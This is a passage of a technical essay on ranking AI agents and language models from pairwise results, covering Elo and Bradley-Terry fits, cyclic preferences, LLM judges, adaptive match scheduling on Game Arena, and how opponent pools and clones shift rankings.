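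Balduzzi and colleagues call the remainder the "cyclic component", which is slightly misleading because the 60%, 60%, 61% example has a remainder of 0.12 in each pairing but no cycle. A large remainder means that the results aren't additive, but finding out whether they contain cycles requires checking the triples of agents.

As in a Bradley-Terry fit, win rates of 0% and 100% need smoothing, and a lopsided score from a handful of matches can then dominate the result. If some pairs never meet, a third part can appear, which *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) describes as inconsistency that can't be resolved locally. For example, if four agents play only the pairings A–B, B–C, C–D and D–A, no three of them have all played each other, but the results can still form a cycle.

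### Multidimensional Elo and the disc model

One response to cycles is to give each agent more numbers. Multidimensional Elo, or *mElo*, which Balduzzi and colleagues propose, keeps the ordinary rating r and adds a pair of coordinates (u, v) to describe the remainder:

log-odds of i over j = rᵢ − rⱼ + (uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ)

The term in brackets changes sign when i and j swap places, as log-odds must, but it isn't a difference between two scores, so it can represent a cycle. In the example, suitable coordinates are A (1, 0), B (−0.91, 0.40), C (0, −1.12) and D (−0.09, 0.72). For A against C, the correction is 1 × (−1.12) − 0 × 0 = −1.12. Adding the rating difference of 0.27 gives −0.85, which is a 30% chance of winning. These coordinates reproduce all six results, which is unsurprising with four agents because the method uses twelve numbers to fit them. Larger pools may need more pairs of coordinates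 to reproduce every result.

Balduzzi and colleagues tried mElo on seven versions of AlphaGo and another Go program, Zen. Three of the programs formed a cycle: AlphaGo with only its value network (which estimates who is winning), AlphaGo with only its policy network (which suggests moves), and Zen.

| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo | mElo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network over policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
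| Policy network over Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen over value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicted the wrong winner twice, and mElo never did. Across all eight programs, mElo cut one measure of total error from 0.85 to 0.35. Some improvement was inevitable because mElo used 24 numbers to describe 28 pairings.

The *disc model* drops the separate rating and uses only the coordinates, so the log-odds are uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ. Each agent can be plotted as a point on a plane, with u and v as its coordinates. Bertrand and colleagues prove that, apart from borderline cases, a single cycle runs through all the agents if the points surround the origin, and there are no cycles if the points all lie to one side of it.

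When there are no cycles, the coordinates can be chosen so that every v is positive, and the formula becomes

log-odds of i over j = vᵢvⱼ(sᵢ − sⱼ), where s = u/v

Bertrand and colleagues call s an agent's *strength* and v its *consistency*. The stronger agent is always the favourite, and consistency determines by how much. If every agent has v = 1, the model is ordinary Elo. The model exactly fits the example that Elo misranked when A, B and C have strengths of 2, 1 and 0 and consistencies of 0.083, 2.43 and 1.21. A is the strongest, but its low consistency keeps all its matches close.

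A single disc can represent an ordering or a cycle, but not both. A real results matrix may need a sum of several discs, and at most one of them can be free of cycles. Bertrand and colleagues mixed an additive game and a cyclic one in equal parts, then predicted results they had hidden. One disc was hardly better than Elo, with a mean squared error of 0.034 against 0.036, while two discs reduced the error to 0.0025.

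### Are real games cycle-free but not additive?

The title of Bertrand and colleagues' paper says that real-world games are transitive, meaning free of cycles. Their evidence for chess is 4.7 million online games between strong players. Most pairs of players in such data meet rarely or never, so Bertrand and colleagues kept only pairs with many games between them. With a threshold of 80 games, the best-fitting disc model was free of cycles. For 1.7 million professional StarCraft II games, the model was less clearly free of cycles, even with a threshold of 200 games. The disc model also predicted hidden results better than Elo on average across a collection of games played by computer agents, with the largest gains in games thought to be cyclic, such as a miniature form of poker.

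The claim is weaker than it sounds, because the paper calls a game transitive if its *largest* disc is transitive, and smaller discs may still contain cycles. The chess players were also elite players who had often played each other, and there is reason to think that cycles are rarer among such players.

### The spinning top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that the amount of cycling depends on skill. They start from the idea that a game worth playing must reward practice, so that experienced players beat beginners, and must have several styles of play that counter one another. At medium skill, many styles are about equally good overall, and who wins depends on which styles meet. Near the top, few strategies are good enough, so style matters less. There are also few strategies near the bottom, because it is hard to lose to everybody.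 If height stands for skill and width for the amount of cycling, the game has the shape of a spinning top.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" includes a proof that enormous cycles exist. In a game with enough moves before the outcome is settled, two strategies can use their opening moves as a code to identify themselves, then play to win or lose according to a prearranged table. The table can contain any set of results, including a cycle. Noughts and crosses allows any table of 47 strategies, and Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Nobody would enter such strategies in a tournament, though, so the proof is little help in judging how common cycles are among agents that are trying to win.

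Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 agents for each of a range of games, including Connect Four and Go on a 3×3 board. Most were standard search programs with different search depths and random seeds. The researchers computed the results matrix and sorted the agents into layers. The top layer contains the agents that receive weight when the matrix is solved as a game. The procedure then removes those agents and solves the remaining game to find the next layer, and so on. In the running example, the top layer is A, B and C, and the second is D. A layer with many agents indicates many styles that counter one another. The middle layers had the most agents, with fewer toward the top and bottom, and the same pattern appeared among the StarCraft II agents from DeepMind's AlphaStar project.

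The main weakness is the sample of agents. A layer's width is a count of agents, so it depends on how many agents of each strength the experimenters happened to create, and Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure doesn't guarantee uniform coverage. They also added agents programmed to lose, to make sure they found the lower tip. Some games don't fit this pattern, such as Colonel Blotto, where the layers keep getting wider as skill increases.

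Studies of human games avoid the problem of artificial agents. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the spinning-top shape in over a billion online chess games. *JiangJun* (2023) also found it in xiangqi (Chinese chess), with the most cycling in the middle of the rating range.

All of this evidence comes from board and video games. If the pattern carries over to negotiation or Werewolf, cycles will be most likely in pools of agents with similar, moderate ability. Assuming that it does is risky, because bluffing games might behave more like Colonel Blotto than like chess.

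### Telling a cycle from noise

Agents of similar ability also produce cycles by chance. If three agents are equally strong and each pair plays once, the results form a cycle a quarter of the time. So finding a cycle means little until someone has worked out how many to expect by chance.

Counting them is easy. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one agent beats both of the others. If agent i beats sᵢ opponents, it plays that part in sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2 triples. Subtracting these from the total number of triples leaves the cyclic ones:

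cyclic triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2

In the example, A, B and C each beat two opponents and D beats none, so the count is 4 − 3 = 1. Four agents can have at most 2. Pokharel and colleagues use a statistic from 1940, the *coefficient of consistency* ζ (zeta), which is 1 minus the count divided by its maximum. Here it is 0.5. A perfectly ordered pool scores 1, and a large pool whose matches are decided at random scores about 0.

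The next step is to fit the additive model and calculate how many cyclic triples it would produce by chance. For any three agents, the chance of a cycle is

PᵢⱼPⱼₖPₖᵢ + PⱼᵢPₖⱼPᵢₖ

where Pᵢⱼ is the chance that i wins the *majority* of its matches against j. The two terms are the two directions in which a cycle can run. Adding this up over all triples gives the expected number.

Under the Bradley-Terry strengths fitted to the four negotiators, the expected number of chance cycles is 0.80 if each pair plays a single match, so observing one would be unremarkable. With 100 matches per pair, the expected number falls to about 0.06, and one observed cycle starts to look real.

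However, the count discards a lot of evidence because it treats a 51–49 result the same as 70–30. If C beats A in 70 matches out of 100, where the fitted model predicts 46, the gap is nearly five standard errors, which is much stronger evidence against additivity than the count provides. With ten matches per pair, the same win rates would be only about one and a half standard errors from the prediction. A small tournament can therefore contain a strong cycle but have too few matches to demonstrate it. The obvious remedy is playing more matches between the three agents.

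### A cycle in simulated soccer

In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play two-a-side soccer in a physics simulator. To choose a fixed set of opponents for testing them, they ran a million matches between ten teams produced by different training methods, which was enough to rule out luck. Each pair played roughly 22,000 matches if the pairs met equally often. They then chose three teams by Nash averaging, a rating method that gives weight only to agents in the equilibrium of the results matrix.

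Team A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. These figures count draws as wins, so on their own they don't quite establish a cycle in the sense used here. If draws count as half wins, A is ahead of B only when fewer than about 19% of their matches were drawn. But the choice of teams also suggests a cycle. Nash averaging would have given all the weight to a team that beat every other, but it split the weight among these three. Liu and colleagues also report that the three played in visibly different styles.

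### A dialogue tournament with two kinds of rating

The evidence from language models is less clear. Bailey (2025), in *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains*, had agents with different personas discuss carbon markets over 45 rounds. Some could keep a memory, search the web or edit their own instructions as they went. Afterwards the agents answered policy questions, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers in pairs. Bailey analysed the results with Elo, with the version of Bradley-Terry that includes draws, and with alpha-Rank, which estimates how much time a population would spend using each agent if its members kept switching to better ones. These are the results for agents built on OpenAI's o4-mini:

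| What the agent could use during the discussions | Elo | Bradley-Terry strength | Alpha-Rank share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, self-editing and web | 1278 | 1.38 | 47% |
| Memory and self-editing | 1234 | 1.26 | 26% |
| Memory and web | 1204 | 0.89 | 2% |
| Memory | 1170 | 0.95 | 25% |
| None of these | 1094 | 0.52 | 0% |

All three methods give the same top two agents. They differ on the agent with memory alone, which is fourth by Elo but has a quarter of the alpha-Rank share, almost as much as the runner-up. Bailey treats a split share as a sign of cycles. A cycle among the three agents with large shares would explain this split, but so would near-ties. The fitted strengths give the leader only about a 52% chance of beating the runner-up, excluding draws, and Bailey doesn't identify a specific cycle. In the other two tournaments, two agents had half the share each, which is too few agents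 for a cycle.

As in a voting arena, the agents never answered one another in the judged part, so any cycle would have come from the judge's preferences.

### Cycles in a judge's preferences

Language-model judges can have cyclic preferences. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) asked a judge to compare three models' answers to the same instruction, two at a time. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the judgments, because judges tend to favour a particular position. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the preferences were inconsistent on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when they were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the preferences were inconsistent on 20.9% to 22.9% of instructions, regardless of which models it compared. Coin tosses would give 25%, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was only slightly more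 consistent than chance.

Yet the cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all the instructions. Among 20 models judged by GPT-4-Turbo, no three formed a cycle in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A overall. Inconsistent judgments were too rare to outweigh the rest. A few cycles appeared when the judge saw each pair only once, in a random order.

The averaged results were still not additive, and the ranking changed with the model used as the fixed opponent. Under strong stochastic transitivity, every opponent would rank the others in the same order. Unless the reversals were noise, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences therefore belong in the second row of the first table, which covers preferences that have no cycles but are irregular enough to make a ranking wrong. Xu and colleagues replaced the fixed opponent with a round-robin and Bradley-Terry ratings, and the rank correlation with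 Chatbot Arena rose from 95.0% to 96.4%.

Averaging results over scenarios or topics can also create cycles. Suppose a tournament has three equally common scenarios. In the first, A always beats B and C, and B always beats C. In the second, the order is B, C, A, and in the third it is C, A, B. Each scenario has a clear winner, but over the whole tournament A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet studied this problem in voting in the eighteenth century. If the combined matrix has a cycle, it is worth checking whether any of the separate matrices has it too.

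Pokharel and colleagues asked three small open-weight models to judge which of two households should have priority for homelessness services, or which of two emergency patients a doctor should see first. The datasets contained 325 to 698 cases, and the models compared about 40% of the possible pairs. The coefficient of consistency ranged from 0.79 to 0.93, which means roughly 2% to 5% of triples were cyclic.

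A model's rankings can be repeatable without being consistent, partly because a judge can make the same contradictory choices every time. When ranking families, Qwen had the lowest consistency of the three models, at 0.79, but the highest correlation between rankings from two separate runs, at 0.93. Llama was more consistent, at 0.87, but the correlation between its runs was lower, at 0.88.

Pokharel and colleagues also argue that these judges' errors don't follow the Bradley-Terry pattern. In their version of that model, the items are evenly spaced in quality, so each new item extends the range. As the list grows, most triples contain items far enough apart to order easily, so the share of cyclic triples falls towards zero. With the real judges, the share stayed about the same.

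But this comparison can't support the conclusion. The shorter lists were random subsets of the same cases, and a random subset has on average the same share of cyclic triples as the full set, whatever process produced the judgments. The average share would therefore not change with list length even if the judges followed Bradley-Terry exactly. A fair test would fit Bradley-Terry to each judge's own comparisons and use the formula above to calculate the expected number of cyclic triples.

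## How the match schedule affects the ranking

In the negotiators' cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 70% of their matches. If a tournament never pairs A with C, the remaining results fit the order A, B, C. A 70% win rate is worth 147 Elo points, so a Bradley-Terry fit puts A 147 points above B and B 147 points above C. A is then 294 points above C and predicted to win 84.5% of their matches, although C would actually win 70% of them. Leaving out A against B instead would put B first, and leaving out B against C would put C first.

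A pairing can have this effect even if it isn't missing altogether. The table shows the fitted gap between A and C when they meet more or less often than the other two pairs do.

| How often A meets C, compared with the other pairs | A's rating minus C's |
|---|---|
| Never | +294 |
| Half as often | +70 |
| Equally often | 0 |
| Twice as often | −56 |

These gaps are calculated with every pair's record exactly matching its true win rate, so they aren't due to luck, and playing more matches on the same schedule wouldn't change them.

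If results were additive, the schedule would affect only the precision of the ratings, because A's record against B and B's against C would correctly predict how A does against C. When results aren't additive, no set of ratings can match all of them, and the pairs that play most have the most influence on the fitted ratings. The schedule can then change the ranking itself, even if the results contain no cycle.

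### Round-robin, Swiss, knockout and adaptive schedules

Round-robins require many matches because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Of the alternatives, a *knockout* requires the fewest matches, eliminating the loser of each pairing until one agent is left. A *Swiss* tournament has a fixed number of rounds and pairs agents with similar records in each round. An *adaptive* schedule uses the results so far to decide which pairs need more matches.

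| Schedule | Pairings among *n* agents | 8 agents | 40 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | 28 | 780 |
| Swiss | *n*/2 per round, usually for about log₂ *n* rounds | 12 | 120 |
| Knockout | *n* − 1 | 7 | 39 |
| Adaptive | depends on the results | up to 28 | up to 780 |

Swiss and adaptive schedules favor matches between evenly matched agents, which give the most information about the gap between the two. In a Bradley-Terry fit, the information from one match is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the stronger agent's chance of winning. This is 0.25 for equal agents and 0.083 for agents 400 Elo points apart, so one even match gives about as much information as three of the lopsided ones. But these schedules tend to leave out matches between strong and weak agents, and a weak agent's ability to counter a strong one's style shows up only if the two play each other.

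In a knockout, the draw can decide who wins. Suppose the four negotiators from the earlier example play one, with a single match per pairing. Each of the other three benefits from meeting D, the weakest, in the first round. If A meets D, A is the favourite to win the tournament, with a 52% chance. If C meets D, C is the favourite with 44%, and if B meets D, B is narrowly the favourite with 35%.

In the chess knockout that launched Game Arena in August 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi K2, o4-mini and, in the final, xAI's Grok 4, each by 4–0, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*. The organisers had announced more than a hundred matches per pair for the round-robin behind the lasting leaderboard, but Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* quotes them as having played "40+". The same article gives estimated ratings of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok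 4. With that gap, o3 should score about 84% against Grok 4, which is consistent with its win in the final.

The knockout showed much less about the other models. Kimi K2 lost to the eventual winner in the first round, which doesn't show whether it was better or worse than the other quarter-final losers. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* reports that the organisers seeded the bracket from preliminary test matches, so the bracket also depended on an earlier ranking.

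*PSYCHEPASS* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used a Swiss schedule to rank 12 models as psychological counsellors. Each model held sessions with the same 100 simulated clients, and a judge model then compared the sessions in pairs. The counsellors never interacted, so the schedule reduced only the number of comparisons the judge had to make. Its four rounds of six pairings covered at most 24 of the 66 possible pairs.

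To check the method, Chen and colleagues ranked six models with both schedules. The Swiss version took 600 comparisons per model and the round-robin took 1,000, and the final ratings did not differ significantly. This was an easier test than the 12-model tournament, because the Swiss schedule left out two-fifths of the comparisons in the test but almost two-thirds of the pairs in the tournament.

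Ricci (2026), in *Age of LLM*, used an irregular schedule because every match cost money. In this strategy game, two models build up forces and exchange messages on a map they can only partly see. Ricci ran 54 matches between 15 models, so at least 51 of the 105 pairs never met. Each model played between 3 and 15 matches, and pairs rarely replayed a match with sides swapped. GPT-5.5 won all seven of its matches, yet the 95% interval for its win rate runs from 59% to 100%. Ricci calls the ranking indicative only and recommends at least 20 matches per pair with sides swapped, or at least 2,100 matches for this pool.

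A Bradley-Terry fit to these results gave nearly the same order as average points per match, with a rank correlation of about 0.99. Ricci warns against treating the agreement as confirmation, because both methods use the same sparse table of wins and losses, which contains no direct evidence about pairs that never met.

### How Game Arena decides when a pair can stop

*Schedule, Rank, Profile*, which Google DeepMind and Kaggle published in November 2026, reports a much larger experiment with an adaptive schedule. The experiment covers 39 models in ten games, including chess, checkers, poker, a bargaining game and two team games. It does not include Werewolf, which Game Arena rates by a different method.

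Each pair starts with a target number of matches, which is 40 in most games. About every four minutes, the scheduler fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results in each game and calculates how confident it can be about the order of each pair:

q = Φ(|θᵢ − θⱼ| / s)

Here s is the standard error of the difference between the two strengths, and Φ is the cumulative Gaussian curve. A q of 0.5 means the results give no indication of which model is stronger. The target stays at its full value until q passes 0.95. Above that, the scheduler multiplies it by 1 − x³, where x = 20(q − 0.95). With a target of 40, a pair with a q of 0.98 gets 30 matches and a pair with a q of 0.99 gets 18. If later results lower q, the target rises again.

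The models played 147,015 matches, 61.7% fewer than the 384,200 they would have played if every scheduled pair had reached its full target. This reduced the cost from $3.81 million to $1.44 million. Pairs within 40 Elo points of each other played 95.6% of their target, while pairs at least 500 points apart played 15.5%. The reduction was largest in Four in a Row, at 72.7%, and smallest in Bargaining, at 50.5%, where the ratings are closest together.

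Some pairs of models never played each other because Google DeepMind and Kaggle retired six older models in October 2026, before several new ones arrived. This left 293 of the 6,972 combinations of pair and game unplayed. The overall leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, has never faced any of the six, so its rating relative to theirs depends entirely on shared opponents, as A's rating relative to C's did in the opening example.

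The confidence formula relies on shared opponents too, because s comes from the fit to all the results in a game. A pair that has met only once or twice can therefore pass 0.95 confidence mainly on indirect evidence. This is efficient if results are additive, but it can end the matches that would reveal a cycle.

Suppose A has beaten B in 28 of 40 matches, B has beaten C in 28 of 40, and C has won both of its first two matches against A. By the scheduler's formula, the fit still ranks A above C with a confidence of about 0.997, and the target for that pair drops from 40 matches to 4. With only three agents, if C kept winning about 70% of its matches against A, the confidence would fall and the target would return to 40. In a pool of 39 models, however, any two share dozens of opponents, so a couple of upsets would usually change the confidence much less.

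### A test against a complete chess tournament

Google DeepMind and Kaggle could check the scheduler against real results only in chess, where 18 models had played a complete round-robin in an earlier tournament, with 40 matches per pair, or 6,120 in all. The researchers replayed that tournament 200 times, shuffling the order of each pair's recorded matches and giving the scheduler a result only when it requested one. For comparison, they also divided the same number of matches equally among all pairs.

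| Agreement with the complete tournament | Adaptive schedule | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Matches used, on average | 1,462 | 1,462 |
| Pairs in the same order | 98.90% | 97.92% |
| Pairs within 40 points in the same order | 75.2% | 61.1% |
| Same top five | 100% of runs | 54.5% of runs |
| Typical error in the ratings | 36.2 points | 34.1 points |

The adaptive schedule ordered the models better but did not estimate the gaps between them any better. This makes sense, since it stops measuring a gap once it is clear which model is ahead.

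The adaptive schedule also did worse at identifying the leader. In the complete tournament, the top two models were only 6.7 points apart, far less than the margin of error. The adaptive schedule put the second model first in 77.5% of runs, while equal shares did so in 47.0%. A fair schedule would put each of two models this close first in about half of runs, so the allocation of matches probably contributed to the difference. The adaptive schedule plays out close pairs in full and cuts other matches short, which gives more weight to the two leaders' head-to-head record. If the second model did well in those matches, whether through luck or style, it would usually come out ahead.

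*Schedule, Rank, Profile* also reports simulated tournaments with up to 50 models, where the scheduler saved as much as 76.3% of matches. The order was right for 99.87% of pairs with confidence above 0.95. But the simulations generate results from a Bradley-Terry model, so they are additive by design and can't show what happens when strong counter-strategies exist. The chess replay uses real results, but skipping matches may affect the ranking more in other games, and nobody has a complete round-robin between these models for bargaining or poker. Completing the schedule in all ten games would cost a further $2.37 million.

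### When new models join

A leaderboard has to add new models without replaying the whole tournament. Game Arena's first release covered 23 models, and 16 more joined in six waves. Adding them took 81,636 matches, instead of the 223,160 required at full match targets. Fifteen of the original models stayed unchanged and played only 2,081 further matches against each other. Of the 105 pairs among these fifteen, two changed order, and no model moved by more than one place.

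This is good evidence that the ranking of unchanged agents can stay stable when the pool changes a lot. It is weaker evidence that the ranking is right, because about 93% of the later fit's matches among these fifteen agents came from the first release.

The other eight original models re-entered with an upgraded *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. All eight gained points, from 20.6 for Grok 4.3 to 101.3 for Claude Opus 4.6, while none of the fifteen unchanged models gained more than 19.2. This suggests that the upgrade accounted for much of the gain, although the pool changed at the same time, so the comparison isn't a controlled test of the harness. Across all 23 original models, 34 of the 253 pairs changed order and one model moved eight places.

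Only about 108 points separate tenth-placed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from thirtieth-placed Claude Haiku 5.5 on Game Arena's unified leaderboard, so changing the software can affect the ranking as much as changing the model.

### Why close opponents pull a newcomer toward the middle

The unified leaderboard combines all ten games into one Bradley-Terry rating per model, giving each game the same total weight. But the models' strengths differ greatly from game to game. Gemini 4 Carbon leads overall with 424 points and ranks first in six of the nine games it played, but last of 39 models in Dots and Boxes, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads by a wide margin.

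Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly equal unified ratings in the first release, 247 and 243. Opus 5 won 54, drew 1 and lost 13 of their matches at four board games. But it lost all eight of their chess games, and Sol also won the poker matches 118 to 82. The nearly equal ratings are accurate only for a particular mix of games.

Google DeepMind and Kaggle found out how much the mix matters by removing each model in turn and adding it back as a simulated newcomer. They drew the results from the ratings already fitted to each game, so a perfect procedure would have returned the model to its old unified rating. Instead, the newcomers ended up closer to the middle of the pool:

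new rating ≈ 0.76 × full-data rating + 44

A model rated 400 on the full data would get about 348, and one rated 100 would get about 120. The top three models finished 61 to 71 points too low. Replacing the random results with their expected values moved no model's final rating by more than 2.5 points, so luck doesn't explain these errors.

The rating gap between two systems depends on how many matches of each game they play. Suppose a newcomer is 600 points stronger than its opponent at chess, so it wins 97% of their chess matches, but the two are equal at bargaining. If they play both games equally often, the newcomer wins 73% overall, which corresponds to a gap of 177 points. If the scheduler stops the chess after 2 matches but allows 20 matches of bargaining, the newcomer wins only 54% overall, and the gap shrinks to 30 points. Giving each game equal total weight doesn't restore the balance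 between games for an individual pair.

In the simulation, 98% of the matchups with a rating gap of at least 400 points in a game stopped after two matches. The live system averaged 6.9 matches on such matchups because it starts new matches before earlier ones have finished. This average is still far below the full target, so the published ratings are probably somewhat compressed too.

Results within each simulated game were additive, so this bias came from combining games in which the models had different strengths, not from cycles or counter-strategies. The order of the models is affected less than their ratings. When *Schedule, Rank, Profile* weights every pair equally in the fit, 22 of the 741 pairs change order and no model moves more than four places.

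### Comparing rules for choosing the next match

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 methods for ranking agents while the data are still coming in. The agents perform tasks separately rather than playing each other. At each step, a method picks a task and two agents, receives both scores and produces a new ranking. The table gives the average error over 10,000 steps in identifying and ordering the top three of eight agents, where zero is perfect.

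| Method | Artificial data | 57 Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Elo, refitted to all results | 0.009 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| Average score, agents chosen at random | 0.003 | 0.242 |
| Average score, promising agents chosen more often | 0.003 | 0.242 |

Elo did well on both. Soft Condorcet Optimization, which searches for the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise results, did best on Atari, partly because of how the methods were scored. Atari has no known true ranking, so Lanctot and colleagues used as their reference the ranking that disagrees least with those from the individual games, which is close to what Soft Condorcet Optimization searches for.

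The study provides less evidence about schedules than its subject suggests, because most of the methods choose both agents at random. The methods in the bottom two rows choose agents differently but have the same errors. Both fail on Atari, which suggests that the problem is averaging scores across very different games. Choosing tasks carefully seemed more useful. When the best agents varied more from one artificial task to another, a method that picked a small, representative set of tasks had an error of 0.037, compared with 0.050 for Elo.

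### Swapping seats and counting whole matches

A schedule also sets who moves first. In Dark Hex, a board game with hidden moves, the first player won 61.6% of 2,424 matches. An agent that always moved first would therefore be rated about 82 points higher than an equally strong opponent. Game Arena avoids this by playing matches in mirrored pairs, with the same random starting conditions and the seats swapped. If only one match of a pair has been played, the scheduler keeps the other on its list even after it is clear which model ranks higher.

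Mirroring also reduces the effect of luck, since each model plays each set of cards or item values once. Bootstrapping mirrored pairs as units narrowed the confidence intervals by about 12% in Bargaining and 10% in poker.

Judges can favour a position as well. When Chen and colleagues had their judge compare every two counselling sessions in both orders, the session placed first won 56.8% of comparisons and the one placed second won 37.5%. They concluded that swapping the order was not enough. It shares the advantage equally between the two models, but the judge's preference for a position still hides real differences in quality. Presenting the sessions in alternating stages reduced the split to 47.4% against 46.0%.

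Finally, the number of results in a table can overstate the amount of evidence. A Game Arena poker match consists of 100 hands between the same two models, and the leaderboard counts it as one result. But in the two team games, where two copies of one model play two copies of another, the scheduler recorded each match's result four times, once for each pair of opposing players.

Counting a result four times halves the apparent standard error. A pair with a true confidence of 0.88 then appears to have 0.99, and the scheduler stops matching the pair too early. In simulations of Word Association, one of the team games, 1.68% of the pairs that passed the 0.95 threshold were in the wrong order. Counting each match once reduced this to 0.26%, but the schedule then saved 69.2% of matches instead of 79.6%. The overcounting also inflated the savings in the live tournament, although the schedule saved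 61.9% of matches in the eight two-player games, which were unaffected.

The same care applies to confidence intervals, so the bootstrap should resample whole matches or whole mirrored pairs. On the unified leaderboard, treating the four copies of each team match as independent narrowed the average interval from 13.8 points to 12.7 without adding evidence.

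## How the choice of opponents affects the ranking

The opponent pool affects the ranking even when the schedule is balanced. In a round-robin, an agent's total score is the sum of its win rates against all the other entrants, with each opponent weighted equally. If two entrants play identically, an agent's results against that style of play count twice.

A *clone* is an entrant that performs exactly like an agent already in the pool. It wins half its matches against the original and has the original's win rate against everyone else. Suppose someone enters a clone of A in the four-negotiator tournament. C beats A 70% of the time, so C's total rises by 0.70. A gains only 0.50 from playing its clone, so C overtakes A. The table shows the effect of cloning each negotiator when every pair still meets equally often.

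| Pool | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 1.90 | 1.60 | 1.75 | 0.75 | A, C, B, D |
| With a clone of A | 2.40 | 1.90 | 2.45 | 0.85 | C, A, B, D |
| With a clone of B | 2.60 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 1.15 | A, B, C, D |
| With a clone of C | 2.20 | 2.30 | 2.25 | 1.00 | B, C, A, D |
| With a clone of D | 2.80 | 2.20 | 2.50 | 1.25 | A, C, B, D |

A, B and C can each come first depending on the opponents, although none of them plays differently. Adding a clone of C drops A from first place to third. Bradley-Terry ratings would give the same orders, because in a balanced round-robin they rank systems in the same order as the totals. Playing more matches wouldn't remove the effect, since the table already uses exact win rates.

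Adding more copies of A strengthens the effect. With enough copies, the tournament mostly measures how each system does against a single opponent, A, and the ranking approaches the order of those results, which is C, A, B, D.

### When one developer enters many similar agents

Tournaments rarely include exact clones of a model, but they often include closely related models. The ten models in He and colleagues' tournament of social games were three GPT, three Gemma and four Qwen models. Models from one family may behave similarly, so a strategy that works against one may work against the others.

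A developer doesn't always gain by entering copies of its system. On average, A scores 0.50 against a copy of itself, while B, which usually loses to A, scores 0.30 and C, which usually beats A, scores 0.70. Adding copies of A therefore moves A further ahead of B but makes it fall behind C.

Entering slightly weaker variants would help A more. If A beat its variant 60% of the time, and the variant otherwise performed like A, A would finish on 2.50 and stay ahead of C on 2.45. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), earlier work by Perlitz and colleagues found the same weakness in rankings by average win rate, where evaluating many models that are almost as good as a target model inflates the target's position. A's developer would gain even more by entering an agent like B, which A usually beats and C usually loses to.

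Entrants can also collude. *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) describes a 2004 prisoner's dilemma tournament with 233 entries, 60 of them from a team at Southampton University. The team's programs could recognise one another and worked together to raise one member's score, and they took the top three places.

### Clones, weak opponents and missing styles

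The share of weak opponents in a pool also affects the ranking. In the original tournament, A, B and C each score a total of 1.00 against the other two, so their order depends entirely on their results against D. A beats D 90% of the time, C 75% and B 60%. The more agents like D a pool contains, the more an agent gains from beating weak opponents reliably, even if it struggles against strong ones. Adding a clone of A puts C in front, but adding a clone of D as well puts A back in front, by 3.30 to 3.20.

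A style of play can also be missing from the tournament. Without C, A would have beaten both its opponents comfortably, and there would have been no sign in the results that a negotiator like C could beat it. Organisers can correct for clones and weak opponents by reweighting existing results, and some equilibrium-based ratings ignore exact clones automatically. Reweighting can't correct for a missing style, because there are no results against it to weight.

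If every pair of systems meets equally often and results satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, a round-robin ranks the systems correctly, apart from luck, whichever opponents are in the pool. If changing the pool of such a tournament reorders the systems by more than luck can explain, strong stochastic transitivity doesn't hold. Even when it does hold, changing the pool can change the gaps between ratings, because strong stochastic transitivity is a weaker condition than additivity.

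### Chess ratings from one engine and from all opponents

*CHSM8* (Badanin, October 2026) rated a group of chess programs in two ways. Most were neural networks that choose a move without searching ahead, including three of Badanin's own. One set of ratings used only each program's score against the chess engine Stockfish, limited to 2000 Elo. The other was a Bradley-Terry fit to all 64,746 games among 20 players, with Stockfish's rating again fixed at 2000.

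| Program | Stockfish only | All games | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 2271 | 2271 | 0 |
| Otter | 2021 | 1972 | −49 |
| ChessLFM with search | 2001 | 1969 | −32 |
| CHSM8, Carlsen version | 1903 | 2022 | +119 |
| CHSM8, base version for player models | 1890 | 2006 | +116 |
| CHSM8, first pretrained version | 1837 | 1953 | +116 |
| Maia-2 | 1657 | 1814 | +157 |

The ratings from Stockfish alone predict that the base version would score 32% against Otter and 35% against ChessLFM with search, but it scored 56% and 57.5%. Badanin points out that a strength-limited engine mixes strong moves with deliberate mistakes, so the single-engine rating measures how well a program plays against that kind of opponent.

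The ratings fitted to all games also have errors. The base version's rating of 2006 predicts a score of about 51% against Stockfish, but its single-engine rating corresponds to a score of 35%. Luck can't explain that difference over 1,000 games. The ratings fitted to all games predict the other matches better than the single-engine ratings do, but they predict the Stockfish match worse, because no single rating fits both the Stockfish match and the others.

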